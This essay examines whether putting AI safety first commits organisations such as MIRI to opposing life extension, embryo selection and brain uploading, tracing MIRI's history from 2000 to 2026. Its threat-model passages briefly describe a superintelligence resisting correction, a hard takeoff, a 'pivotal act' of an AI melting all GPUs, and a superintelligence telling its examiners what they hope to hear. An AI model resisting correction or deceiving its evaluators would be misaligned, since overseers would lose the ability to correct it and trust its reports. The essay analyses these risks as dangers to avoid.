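# Does putting AI safety first mean opposing uploading, life extension and other human enhancement?

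## The question and the different things "opposition" can mean

Human enhancement means using technology to extend people's lifespan, health and intellect beyond their present limits. AI safety means keeping advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. Many founders of AI safety research also championed enhancement, and hoped to live far longer, think better, or even run as software. Critics have nonetheless said that anyone who puts AI safety first must oppose these technologies, or at least delay them. They have usually criticised the Singularity Institute, a research organisation founded in 2000 and renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Other critics have complained that the institute is too attached to enhancement.

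The charge of opposition is hard to assess because "opposing" a technology can mean anything from thinking it immoral to spending money on something else. The answer also depends on which technology the critic has in mind.

### The technologies

Life extension is medicine that slows, stops or reverses ageing, rather than treating single diseases. One branch is cellular reprogramming, which uses a few genes normally active in the embryo to make old cells more youthful. In April 2026 a doctor in California gave the first such injection to a human patient, a man in his early seventies with advanced glaucoma. According to National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026), this phase of the trial will include 12 patients and test only whether the treatment is safe. Three people had received it by October, when Park (2026), in *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First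 Time in People*, reported that it appeared safe and that two of them showed early signs of better vision. There is still no treatment for ageing in the whole body.

Intelligence enhancement means making biological humans more capable thinkers, for example by gene editing, brain-computer interfaces or embryo selection. Embryo selection is already on sale. A laboratory reads the genomes of several IVF embryos and predicts their traits, and the parents choose which one to implant. The company Nucleus Genomics offers predictions of intelligence alongside screening for about 2,000 hereditary diseases, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*. The value of these predictions is disputed. Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, notes that professional bodies have called the industry's promises premature and reckless, and that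 scientists disagree.

Whole brain emulation, or uploading, means scanning a particular brain in enough detail to run a working copy of it as software. The copy has to reproduce the causes of behaviour inside the brain as well as the behaviour itself. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can imitate the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up. An emulation would recall the memory or report that there was none.

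In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers sorts the possible uploading procedures by what happens to the original brain. In destructive uploading, technicians freeze the brain, record its structure layer by layer and load the result into a computer model. In gradual uploading, tiny devices each learn to imitate a single neuron and then take its place, until no biological neurons remain. Non-destructive uploading would need a scanner fine enough to record neurons and synapses while leaving the brain intact, and Chalmers did not expect one soon.

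Existing methods point towards destructive uploading, since researchers map a brain's wiring by slicing it up after death. They have complete maps for worms and fruit flies, but the largest piece of human brain mapped at that resolution is about one cubic millimetre. Even fruit fly brains are not yet running as software. After a burst of online videos in which virtual flies seemed to play computer games, Mineault (2026) pointed out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that most of the demos he could check had no working loop from the fly's senses to its movements. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons finds it plausible that a human emulation will arrive in the next few decades, though not in the next few years.

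Whether uploading would extend anyone's life is a separate question. Chalmers thinks that a good enough upload would be conscious. If surgeons replaced a patient's neurons one at a time with perfect functional substitutes, it is hard to believe that experience would vanish with a single replacement, or fade while the patient insisted that nothing had changed. He is much less sure that the upload would be the same person. If the scan left the original person alive, most of us would say that the upload was a copy, and it is odd to think that killing the original would turn the copy into him. If it would not, destructive uploading kills the person and leaves someone very similar behind.

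### Why the worry about superintelligence began among transhumanists

Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to exceed present human limits of lifespan, health and intellect. According to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), the biologist Julian Huxley seems to have been the first to use the word, in 1957. An organised movement came a generation later, when Max More and Tom Morrow started *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and the Extropy Institute in 1992. The institute's email list introduced many people to the ideas. In 1998 Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, partly to give the movement some academic respectability.

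These people already thought technology could realistically remake the human condition, perhaps within their own lifetimes, so they were readier than most to take superintelligence seriously, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. More's definition of transhumanism listed "artificial ultraintelligence" along with life extension and space habitation. Superintelligence inspired both hope and fear, because a machine clever enough to abolish ageing would also be clever enough to do harm on the same scale. In 2002 Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" for events that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently cripple its potential, and he placed superintelligence high on his list of such risks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, was meanwhile trying to work out how to program an AI to be friendly to humans.

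The basic argument for worrying about AI starts from the premise that designing machines is an intellectual task. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task could therefore design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. The statistician I. J. Good described this "intelligence explosion" in 1965. The final system would act on the goals its makers actually gave it, which might differ from the goals they meant to give it. A few simple rules would not prevent this mismatch; Yudkowsky argued that rules like Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics would have deadly unintended consequences. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would have a reason to resist correction, because correction would keep it from reaching them, and people would be too weak to force the change. The result could be human extinction, so people might not get a second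 attempt. Alignment means making an AI's goals and behaviour what its makers or humanity want, and the argument concludes that people need to solve this problem before superintelligence arrives.

One can dispute any step of this argument, but someone who accepts every step has a strong reason to put AI safety first. The question is what else doing so commits them to.

### Five claims that critics run together

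Here, "putting AI safety first" means that an organisation judges AI safety to be the best use of its next dollar and hour of work. Someone who concludes that such an organisation must oppose enhancement could be relying on any of the following.

1. Enhancement is bad in itself.
2. Research towards enhancement raises the risk from AI.
3. Enhanced people would raise the risk from AI.
4. Slowing AI delays enhancement.
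5. Money and talent given to AI safety are not given to enhancement.

These claims differ greatly in how strongly they connect the priority to opposition. Opposition would be a logical implication of the priority if holding it and favouring enhancement were contradictory. It would be a practical consequence if the priority, together with some facts about the world, gave the organisation reason to act in ways that hold enhancement back. Sometimes people have found only that enhancement ranks below safety.

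Some people believe that enhancement is bad in itself. Leon Kass, who chaired President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics, comes close to this view. In Bostrom's account, Kass fears that mastery over human nature would drain the meaning from the life cycle, sex and work. Francis Fukuyama, whom people often group with Kass, is making more of a prediction. He expects enhancement to destroy the shared human quality that grounds equal rights, and oppression to follow. The argument about superintelligence doesn't imply Kass's position, because its premises concern machines with the wrong goals and leave open whether a human life of three hundred years would be a good one. To reach his position, a safety organisation would have to add his premise about the worth of unaltered human nature, which it could accept or reject without changing its beliefs about AI.

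Someone can also reject one procedure and still support enhancement. The transhumanist writer Gennady Stolyarov favours indefinite life, but he thinks that copying a mind to a computer and then killing the body defeats the purpose for anyone who wants to go on existing. In *Transhumanism and Mind Uploading Are Not the Same*, Stolyarov (2013) prefers repairing the body and replacing its parts bit by bit.

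The claim that enhancement research raises AI risk needs much more factual support. The research would have to produce knowledge or tools that AI developers could use, and the resulting speed-up would have to do more harm than the enhancement did good. Whether these conditions hold depends on the technology. Brain emulation research might help developers learn how to build a mind, but an injection that rejuvenates an optic nerve would not. *Whole brain emulation*, a profile by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that ranks world problems, outlines the worry that data gathered for emulation could yield insights into how brains work. Developers could use those insights to build brain-inspired AI that copies no particular person and may be less safe. The profile also lists points in favour of emulation, including that an emulation might keep human motives and might be easier to understand than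 other AI. It doesn't conclude which side is stronger. If the considerations against emulation were stronger, an organisation that put AI safety first would have a real reason to oppose that research for as long as the danger lasted, but it would still have no reason to oppose a drug against ageing.

Someone could think the research harmless and still fear the people it produced. Smarter humans might speed up the development of dangerous AI more than they speed up the work of making it safe. Emulations could themselves be dangerous, since their owners could copy them and run them faster than a biological brain. 80,000 Hours points out that humanity might then face two dangerous transitions, one to emulations and another to some more capable AI. These concerns would commit a safety organisation to opposing enhancement only if the enhanced people did more harm than good and arrived in time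 to matter. A child born this year from a selected embryo will not be doing research until the 2040s.

The claim that slowing AI delays enhancement probably has the most truth in it, but it applies only to organisations that ask for a slowdown, not to those that work on alignment without asking for one. If AI would have brought the enhancements sooner, without causing a disaster first, then slowing it does delay them, and people will die in the meantime whom the technology might have saved. An organisation can accept this delay without wanting it, just as a town that closes an unsafe bridge doesn't want slower ambulances. But it still has to show that the delay is justified, and not being hostile to life extension doesn't show that.

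In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy called for giving up work on AI, nanotechnology and genetics because of the dangers he expected from each. His critics replied that such bans were unrealistic, would deprive people of great benefits, and might raise the risk by driving research underground or abroad. Joy named genetics as a target, so delaying it was a purpose of his policy. An organisation that asks only for a slowdown in AI has made no such demand, and a critic who says it opposes genetics needs further evidence.

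### Money and talent

The remaining complaint, about resources, is trivially true, because a dollar spent on AI safety can't also be spent on ageing. A simple example with small numbers can settle whether that counts as opposition.

Suppose a foundation has $6 million. It estimates that the first $6 million spent on AI safety does 10 units of good per million, and that further spending would do only 4 units per million because the best projects would already be funded. It estimates that ageing research does 5 units per million at any level of spending, so it gives everything to AI safety. If its budget grows to $10 million, the first $6 million still goes to AI safety, but the other $4 million goes to ageing research, where it does 20 units of good instead of 16. The foundation's opinion of ageing research is the same under both budgets, even though it funds that research only under the larger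 one.

Ranking AI safety above ageing research means only that the foundation gives AI safety a higher estimated value. To oppose ageing research on the merits, it would have to put the value of that research below zero, so that it would rather the work not happen at all. One way to test this is to offer the foundation the chance to send a stranger's spare million to ageing research without anyone losing out. It would accept if it only ranks AI safety higher, so a refusal would mean it has some objection to the research, and we should ask what that objection is.

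Without this distinction, the charge would also make every donor to AI safety an opponent of malaria nets and public libraries, and every donor to ageing research an opponent of AI safety. Nobody talks that way about other causes. In *Singularity Summit* (2010), the charity evaluator GiveWell held both that AI carried enormous risks and that the Singularity Institute was not a strong opportunity for a donor. One commenter answered that, for anybody who adds up total welfare, even a fairly small cut in existential risk should beat the best charity for people now alive. Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, replied that he did value future generations, but that he had heard no proposal that convinced him it would reduce the risk by more than ordinary good works would. He and the commenter ranked the causes differently, but it would be bizarre to describe Karnofsky as opposed to human survival.

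80,000 Hours treats emulation in a similar way in its profile. It would love to see more people working on the issue, but says they might do even more good on one of its top priorities. It also has doubts about speeding up the technology, but these concern AI risk and would remain even if money were unlimited.

Ranking can turn into something worse if it leads a foundation to take money away from the lower-ranked cause. Suppose the foundation spends $1 million persuading a government to move $50 million from ageing research to AI safety. Ageing research loses money it was going to receive, and its supporters may reasonably treat the foundation as an opponent, whatever it privately thinks of their work. Scale matters too. National Geographic reports that private investors started a single anti-ageing company, Altos Labs, with $3 billion. If a foundation spends its $10 million on other causes,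 that is a third of one per cent of the money Altos Labs started with.

Talent is scarcer than money in some of these fields. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, and that the presence or absence of one of them can shape the whole field. If a safety laboratory hired 25 of them, the field would lose a twentieth of its workforce, a sizeable effect even if nobody intended it. But people also move in the other direction. Schons, one of the field's organisers, took up emulation chiefly because he hoped it would help contain the risks of advanced AI. Nobody seems to have counted how many people move each way, and a critic would need that count to argue that AI safety takes more talent from the field than it brings in.

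### A cryonicist who wants AI halted

A woman could sign up for cryonics, donate only to AI safety groups, and support a halt on advanced AI. Cryonics, an idea Robert Ettinger launched in 1962, preserves people at very low temperature after legal death, in the hope that later medicine can repair and revive them. A hostile observer would see a contradiction in paying for a distant future while trying to stop the technology most likely to bring it about.

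She does not think life extension is bad in itself, because she is buying a speculative form of it. Her donations reflect a ranking, but only a partial one, since she also spends money on cryonics that could have gone to AI safety. We cannot tell from her three choices whether she believes that enhancement research or enhanced people would make AI more dangerous. She might believe this about brain emulation, which would give her a reason to want it delayed until somebody has solved alignment. But she would have no reason to want it never developed, since her own revival might depend on it.

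The halt could delay an enhancement that she wants for herself. If safe AI would have produced the means of revival by 2050 and the halt pushes that back to 2090, she has helped to cause the delay. Her position is consistent if she thinks that AI built without the halt would probably kill everyone, including frozen patients. But the delay is easier for her to accept than for some others. She can wait forty years in storage, provided that the storage lasts (two early cryonics organisations went bankrupt, and their patients thawed). Her eighty-year-old neighbour, who has no cryonics contract, cannot wait, and may fairly ask whether the danger is large enough to justify the delay. The two would be disagreeing about the risks and drawbacks of a policy. The neighbour could call her an opponent of life extension only if she also did something else, such as lobbying to cut the budget for ageing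 research or asking for a halt broad enough to cover that research.

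## What the Singularity Institute and MIRI have said and done about enhancement

The Singularity Institute set out in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as it could. Now called MIRI, it wants governments to stop anyone from building such AI. Its leaders have said throughout that they want people to live longer and think better. They have changed their minds about whether enhancement should come before superintelligence, after it or by means of it, but they have always put far more work into AI than into enhancement.

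### Speed first

Yudkowsky (1999) wrote *The Plan to Singularity* for the institute before it existed. The plan defined the Singularity as the technological creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence, so a sufficiently enhanced person would have qualified. Yudkowsky chose AI because he thought it would be easier to develop than intelligence enhancement, as he explained in part of an appendix. He raised no moral objection to enhancement.

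He was in a hurry because he thought nanotechnology, or machinery built at the scale of molecules, was the technology most likely to wipe out the human race. He proposed building a "seed AI" that would start out less intelligent than a human but be able to redesign itself. Each redesign would make it better at the next one, until it was powerful enough to prevent a catastrophe. He set 2010 as the target date but would have preferred 2005.

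Yudkowsky's plan was to release the AI's core design as open-source software and let an industry grow around it, because he expected more programmers to bring faster progress. If governments tried to regulate AI development, he wanted his side to be ready to fight or evade the rules, and he thought the project might have to move to Australia or even China.

Yudkowsky founded the institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. It soon dropped its open-source plan in favour of a private research team, but it still wanted to build AI quickly. In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI explained that haste had seemed safe because the founders assumed that greater-than-human intelligence entails greater-than-human morality. If so, nobody would need to work out which goals to give an AI, and it would be better for it to arrive sooner. Yudkowsky then looked into how to make an AI friendly and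 concluded that he had been completely wrong about the link between intelligence and morality. Around 2003 the institute turned to the problem now called alignment.

Yudkowsky once assumed that greater intelligence brings morality with it. If that were true, smarter humans would be morally better, and a safety organisation could welcome them without hesitation. After he gave up the assumption, he needed another reason to trust enhanced people, and he and his colleague Nate Soares did not publicly give one until many years later.

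Long after 2003, the institute's website still gave its purpose as speeding up the Singularity so that people would enjoy the benefits sooner. When a reader wrote in to ask about this sentence, staff replied that it was out of date. The introductory text, which the blogger Nova (2004), in *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* copied out, was less dated. It listed three ways in which humanity might create smarter-than-human intelligence: enhancing the human brain, linking brains directly to computers, and AI. So a year after the turn to alignment, the institute was still presenting enhancement as one way to reach the Singularity.

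Yudkowsky has since asked readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. That's a reason not to hold the 1999 plan against him today, but the plan is still good evidence of the institute's original views, which were not hostile to enhancement.

### Yudkowsky's case for transhumanism

Yudkowsky's fullest statement of his own values came after the turn to alignment, so he can't disown it as early work. His essay *Transhumanism as Simplified Humanism* (2007) begins with a six-year-old girl lying unconscious on a railway line. He says that one should obviously save her, and that one should just as obviously cure a 45-year-old of a debilitating illness. He then asks whether these judgments follow from a general rule that life and health are good, and death and sickness bad. If they do, it would also be good to save a 95-year-old from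 dying of old age and to restore a failing 120-year-old to full vigour, if somebody had the means.

He argues that people who disagree must think the rule reverses at some age, and that they should explain which age and why. He calls transhumanism "simplified" humanism because it leaves out this exception for age. It also makes no exception for unfamiliar methods. Stretchers, penicillin, gene therapy and technologies not yet invented are all acceptable if they save the patient.

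Yudkowsky makes the same argument about intelligence. Suppose a nine-year-old boy has an IQ of 120, and a brain disease will gradually lower it to 110 unless somebody intervenes. Most people would want to protect him. His sister has an IQ of 110, and a treatment could gradually raise it to 120. Yudkowsky says that if 120 is better than 110 for the boy, it is also better for the girl. He sees no point at which more life or more intelligence stops being good, and the prospect of living a million years doesn't trouble him.

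Someone might reject this argument because they value what a person already has above what she could gain, and so care more about the boy's loss than about his sister's improvement. But even if the argument fails, nobody who held these views could think that enhancement is bad in itself, so the critics' picture of Yudkowsky is wrong on the first of the five possible grounds for opposition.

The essay settles less about the other four. Yudkowsky specifies that the sister's treatment has no negative side effects, and a technology that made an AI catastrophe more likely would have a very large one. He also limits transhumanism, as a moral philosophy, to the question of whether a long healthy life is desirable if it is physically possible. He doesn't discuss the order in which technologies should arrive, or what to do when saving some people now puts everybody at risk later. He could therefore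 believe everything in the essay and still want to delay a particular line of research. It is also a personal essay on his own website. The institute paid for his work but did not adopt the essay as policy.

### The workshop after the 2009 summit

For several years the institute ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, which brought transhumanists together with scientists and technology investors. The 2009 summit drew about 900 people, according to the magazine Reason. At a much smaller workshop afterward, participants discussed whether they would rather see uploads or AI arrive first.

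One participant wrote afterwards that almost everyone had hoped for uploads first, including the writer, Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson and all of the institute's people. By this account, the only dissenters were people who were building advanced AI without working on how to make it friendly. Someone else who described the occasion said that literally everyone had wished for uploads first. These informal recollections, posted online, disagree about whether the vote was unanimous, but they agree that the institute's own staff wanted uploads first, which is the relevant point for the charge of opposition.

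The wish had more to do with AI than with uploading. A third person, who had discussed it with attendees, got the definite impression that they were mainly afraid of a "hard takeoff", in which an AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it too quickly for anyone to react. They were not especially optimistic about brain emulation. An upload would at least start with human motives, whereas an AI designed from scratch could have almost any motives.

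The institute did not start promoting emulation research after that. According to one account of the workshop, this was because it would gladly have taken accurate uploads but did not see how to get them without somebody first using the same neuroscience to build dangerous brain-inspired AI. Whether or not that fear was sound, it shows that people can sincerely want a technology and still hesitate to speed up the research behind it.

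A second reason was about priorities, not danger. Someone familiar with the thinking at the Singularity Institute and at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre in Oxford, wrote a little later that people at both thought it would probably be safer for emulations to come first, though further analysis might overturn that. They were much less sure that hastening emulation was the best use of additional money. The theory needed to build a safe AI might take decades and couldn't be rushed at the end, whereas governments might be able to prepare for emulations at shorter notice. If so, work on the theory had to start early, even if one hoped that emulations would come first. The foundation in Section 1 made a similar ranking when it put AI safety ahead of ageing research, and such a ranking is compatible with wanting emulation very much.

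One of the institute's fundraising drives paid for an analysis of how AI and emulation would each affect the risk of human extinction. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon presented joint work with Carl Shulman on whether emulations could help people build safe AI. The institute also published Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganism* (2010), which considers what might happen once anyone could cheaply copy an emulation. Shulman argued that evolutionary pressure would favour groups of related copies whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such groups could become powerful enough to override human values. They could also cooperate unusually well, which might help the world solve problems that no country can solve alone, such as a dangerous race to build AI.

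In that paper, the institute was treating emulation as a technology with large and uncertain effects on what it cared about most. It would have had little use for the second half if it opposed uploading, or for the first half if it simply promoted uploading.

### A limited AI and one decisive act

In the meantime, the institute still planned to build the AI itself. In a 2011 interview with GiveWell, it described its work as laying the groundwork for a project to build a Friendly AI, which could cost several million dollars a year once the right team was available. Enhancement would be one of the benefits that followed. A superintelligence that shared humanity's goals could presumably work out how to stop ageing, so there would be no need for a separate programme.

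That plan requires getting a superintelligence's goals entirely right, which is very hard. People around MIRI later discussed a more modest plan, in which an AI with limited abilities and a limited task would be used once by its makers to get the world out of danger. They called this a "pivotal act". Yudkowsky's circle used "pivotal" strictly, for events that make a large difference a billion years later, for good or ill, typically by settling whether humanity survives the arrival of AI or by greatly changing the odds. Human intelligence enhancement could count as pivotal if it made the best enhanced people significantly smarter than anyone alive today.

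The best-known example of a pivotal act, which Yudkowsky used as an illustration, is to have an AI melt all the GPUs, the specialised chips used to train AI systems. Nobody else could then build a dangerous AI. A commenter on the essay *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* preferred a gentler act, in which the AI's makers would use it to develop accurate, fast-running emulations of human brains and then run thousands of copies of their best thinkers.

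Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that the AI makes it possible to emulate ten outstanding researchers, with a hundred copies of each, and that every copy runs a hundred times faster than a biological brain. Together, these thousand researchers would do 100,000 years of work in one calendar year. The attraction is that if alignment is a problem talented people could solve given enough time, emulation would give them that time while their competitors had only a year.

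Under this plan, uploading is part of the safety strategy, and the first AI is the tool for achieving it. The limited AI has to come before uploading, and it must be both capable enough to solve one of the hardest problems in neuroscience and safe enough to trust with the solution. Limiting its task makes the safety problem smaller but does not remove it. According to a colleague at MIRI, Yudkowsky thinks that any AI that can do the things people most want from it, such as inventing longevity technology, would be extremely hard to make safe, and that it would be easier by many orders of magnitude to build an equally capable AI that did not care about human beings.

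In 2017 MIRI began an ambitious new programme of alignment research. At the end of 2020 Soares wrote that the effort had "largely failed", and that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. If nobody could build even a limited AI safely, nobody could use one to develop the uploads that were meant to protect people from dangerous AI. Soares and Yudkowsky later proposed reversing the order, with human enhancement first and superintelligence much later.

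### The strategy update of January 2024

MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced its change of direction in an update that set out three objectives. MIRI wanted major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until humanity understood the subject far better and could keep such systems out of careless or malicious hands. It also wanted to explain the danger to a broad audience and to continue some research, though policy and communications would probably take priority.

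Enhancement comes up only in two footnotes, not in the three objectives. People often quote these footnotes as evidence of what MIRI wants. The footnotes differ in whose view they express and how firmly.

In the second footnote, attached to the objective about a halt, MIRI writes that it would be "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never developed superintelligence, and refers to an essay by Soares arguing that an amazing future requires it. MIRI uses "we" here, so this is the organisation's position. It adds that regulators might struggle to tell when it had become safe to lift the halt. One alternative, "proposed by Nate", is for researchers to stop trying to build general AI from scratch and pursue whole brain emulation or cognitive enhancement instead. The risks would be far lower and the criteria for success much clearer, and the world could still have many of the near-term benefits of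 a well-aligned AI.

To apply the clear criteria mentioned in the footnote, officials could compare an emulation with what friends and records reveal about the original person, or check whether an enhanced researcher solves harder problems and still behaves decently. Neither check would be perfect, but people have a lot of practice judging other people and none judging the goals of a superintelligence, which might have every reason to give the answers its examiners hoped for.

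MIRI as an organisation says that never building superintelligence would be a disaster. It also passes on one man's suggestion for what to do in the meantime, but does not promise to work on it or to ask governments to adopt it.

The third footnote goes further, but it gives the view of Soares and Yudkowsky rather than of everyone at MIRI. It follows a remark that alignment research may not succeed in time, and it first says that people at MIRI differ in how hopeful they are about this. Soares and Yudkowsky think that people are not yet clever enough to be working on technical alignment at all. They would rather humanity enhance itself first, for example through uploading, and leave alignment to the smarter people who result.

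Yudkowsky said, in a remark that a reader quoted beneath MIRI's update, that he no longer thought the present civilisation would get to alignment with 30 to 50 years of hard work. "You'd need intelligence augmentation first," he added. He argued that today's institutions cannot tell real progress on alignment from bogus progress, so more time alone would not help.

A critic who had urged much the same course on MIRI since 2011 still had reservations when MIRI came to agree. As the critic remembered it, MIRI had rejected the idea because it was overconfident that it could quickly solve both AI and alignment, and it was now probably overconfident in the other direction. Whoever is right about how hard alignment is, this history counts against the view that putting AI safety first must lead to opposing enhancement. Over those years, Yudkowsky and Soares grew more worried about AI and also more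 enthusiastic about enhancement. They came to think that people would have to become smarter before they could make AI safe.

But their beliefs don't automatically become MIRI's. The update describes MIRI as a place where people with a loose set of shared intuitions have teamed up, and says MIRI does not want to build in more doctrine than that. It adds that staff should drop any old "stereotypical" MIRI belief that proves wrong. The footnotes include a dissent by a colleague, Lisa Thiergart, who thought the organisation should keep a substantial focus on research. A MIRI employee could think that ordinary humans might still solve alignment, or that uploading is a fantasy, without contradicting any of MIRI's objectives.

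### The book and its recruiting page

In their 2025 book for the general public, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with present methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. They call for an international halt, and MIRI staff helped them draft a treaty, which they published on the book's website.

The same website has a page, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, for people who want to help make humans more intelligent. It is the most practical thing anyone connected with MIRI has published on the subject. The page invites biotechnology researchers, investors, policymakers and capable generalists to get in touch through a form. The authors warn that they are not experts in the relevant biotechnology, but they know people in the field and offer to introduce funders, scientists and policymakers to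 one another.

The page also gives a reason to trust enhanced people, which Yudkowsky had lacked since he stopped believing that intelligence brings morality. It argues that humans come "pre-aligned", in the sense that they share basic motivations and can usually follow one another's reasoning. Some very clever people are also very altruistic, and other humans have some chance of telling the kind ones from the sociopaths. This claim is much weaker than the one from 2000, because it allows that a brilliant person can be wicked and requires only that we be better at spotting a wicked human than a wicked machine.

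The authors hope that a modest improvement in human intelligence would be enough. They suggest that researchers "one or two steps beyond Einstein" might notice their own blind spots and produce a theory of intelligence that works for alignment on the first attempt. If that failed, smarter people might still write better treaties and laws, and might advance science and medicine so fast that there was less reason to rush into superintelligence for its benefits. Whether enhanced people would do more good than harm is disputed, but the two men are asking investors to fund enhancement even though they want the world to halt AI.

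They also want governments to treat human genetics differently from AI. The people they would like to hear from include officials who want to write "innovation-positive" rules for the new technologies. For AI, they want a worldwide ban with real enforcement. A general suspicion of powerful technology, like Joy's in 2000, would not easily explain why they want lighter regulation of human genetics.

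The reading list at the end of the page shows what kind of enhancement they have in mind there. Seven of its ten items concern genetic changes to embryos or reproductive cells, including a 2014 paper by Shulman and Bostrom on repeated rounds of embryo selection. Two are about adults: one is an argument that adults might be able to raise their intelligence by editing the genes in their own brains, and the other is speculation about brain-computer interfaces. The remaining item is a general survey of methods. No item is specifically about whole brain emulation, although both footnotes in the 2024 update had named uploading as an example of what humanity should pursue. The omission may only reflect the intended readers, who are biologists, so it is not enough to conclude that Yudkowsky and Soares no longer favored uploading.

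Yudkowsky has made the same case elsewhere in his own name. Faggella interviewed him for a podcast series on how the world should govern advanced AI, and the interview's title, *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*, roughly describes the position Yudkowsky had come to hold.

The latest entries on MIRI's updates page, as of November 2026, cover the growing public debate about a slowdown, a memo on what Chinese officials have said about governing AI, a workshop at a machine learning conference, a news service called AI StopWatch and a giveaway of 1,000 electronic copies of the book. None is about enhancement. One entry is a piece by the researcher Aaron Scher that Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed "on behalf of MIRI", so the leaders can evidently commit the organisation to a view. They do not appear to have done so for the view that humanity should enhance itself before attempting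 alignment.

### What MIRI has paid for

MIRI has praised enhancement, but its appeal to donors at the end of 2025 mentioned no laboratory, grant or fellowship for it. The appeal, part of MIRI's first fundraiser in six years, described two main teams, one working on communications, with about seven full-time staff, and the other on AI governance. MIRI also supported a small amount of technical alignment research. Its expenses were between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024, and about $7.1 million in 2025.

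MIRI said that its description was not exhaustive, and it does not publish complete lists of its projects, so a small grant may have gone unnoticed. A large programme would be harder to miss, and MIRI, which was trying to raise $6 million from people sympathetic to its aims, would have had good reason to mention one. The known contributions are cheaper: some analysis of emulation around 2010, years of advocacy by Yudkowsky and Soares, and a web page with a form.

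One reader publicly asked what was preventing MIRI from investing massively in human enhancement. The question is fair if Soares and Yudkowsky really think enhancement has to come before alignment. Saying that AI safety ranks higher doesn't answer it, because on their account enhancement is itself AI safety work, or at least the next step in it.

A better answer is timing. In the autumn of 2023 MIRI polled most of its researchers on when they expected general AI, and the median answer was nine years, or about 2032. A child born this year from a selected embryo would be about six by then. If the median researcher is right and nothing slows AI down, almost no money spent on better embryos will help with alignment in time. A halt could give the children time to grow up. Someone who holds both beliefs could sensibly spend the first several million dollars on getting the halt, and regard part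 of that spending as an investment in enhancement. This argument wouldn't apply to methods that worked on adults, but those are the most speculative items on the reading list.

The other consideration is skill. MIRI's staff know about AI and can write about it for politicians and the public. Its leaders admit they are not experts in the biotechnology, and it isn't obvious that they would pick good projects in gene editing or embryology.

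I don't think this fully excuses the record. A sceptic could reasonably say that half a million dollars a year would have shown more conviction than a form.

 That criticism is about priorities and follow-through, however, and it is a different complaint from the one that MIRI wants enhancement stopped.

Others have begun to fund work on enhancement. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has held a grant round for "human self-enhancement and empowerment". *SFF's HSEE grant round*, written by a researcher seeking projects in human intelligence amplification, lists areas of interest that include brain gene editing, brain interfaces, the engineering of reproductive cells, and ethics and policy. The fund also offered MIRI a matching grant of $1.6 million for its 2025 appeal, so at least one donor sees no contradiction in supporting both MIRI and enhancement.

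## Whether research on uploading makes dangerous AI more likely

People who put AI safety first have more reason to oppose research on whole brain emulation than research on any other kind of enhancement, even if they have nothing against emulations themselves. At the 2009 workshop, the Singularity Institute's staff wanted uploads to arrive before AI, but worried that the neuroscience needed for uploading would lead to brain-inspired AI first. If they were right, a laboratory working towards an upload could help somebody else build the dangerous AI that uploads were supposed to protect us from.

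### How brain research could lead to dangerous AI

Emulation needs powerful computers, detailed images of a brain, and enough computational neuroscience to turn the images into a working model. In her talk on the subject, Salamon thought that computational neuroscience was the most likely bottleneck, and that more research funding could speed up progress in the field. But she pointed out that progress on all three would also help people build brain-inspired AI.

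Brain-inspired AI requires less knowledge of the brain than an emulation does. An emulation has to reproduce a particular person's brain in detail, but a company that wants a capable machine can stop once it knows the general principles by which brains learn. It doesn't need anybody's memories, and it has no commercial reason to reproduce whatever makes people feel guilt or compassion. The resulting AI might learn as well as a person does without having had a human upbringing or human motives.

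Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, compared brain-inspired AI with emulation and with AI designed from scratch. He followed Bostrom in ranking brain-inspired AI as the least safe, because the more closely a machine resembles a brain, the messier it is and the harder it is to give it chosen goals. The machine starts to inherit human values from the person its makers copied only when the resemblance becomes very close. Plotting safety against similarity to the brain therefore gives a J-shaped curve, with brain-inspired AI at the lowest point and emulation at the highest.

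Eth's ranking of the two lower points may be out of date. He pictured AI as algorithms that programmers devise and write. Today's leading systems are huge trained networks that their makers can't fully interpret, so they may be nearly as messy as anything based on a brain. If so, brain-inspired AI would be less of a step down in safety, although developing it sooner could still leave less time to prepare.

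In a recent online essay, a critic of emulation research argued that it is harmful by default. The critic accepts that a true human emulation would be worth its risks, but objects to "partial brain emulations", which reproduce some of what makes brains powerful without reproducing a person. A partial emulation could be a working patch of cortex, or even a model of one neuron that stayed accurate over long periods. The critic says that solving nearly all of the problems on the way to an emulation would be wonderful, but that solving between 5% and 95% of them would be quite bad, and that a real research programme is far more likely to finish in that range than above it.

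The critic doubts that anyone could avoid the problem by running a single project in secret until it has a complete emulation, because such a large project would probably leak over so many years. Researchers change jobs, and rivals benefit from merely learning that a method works.

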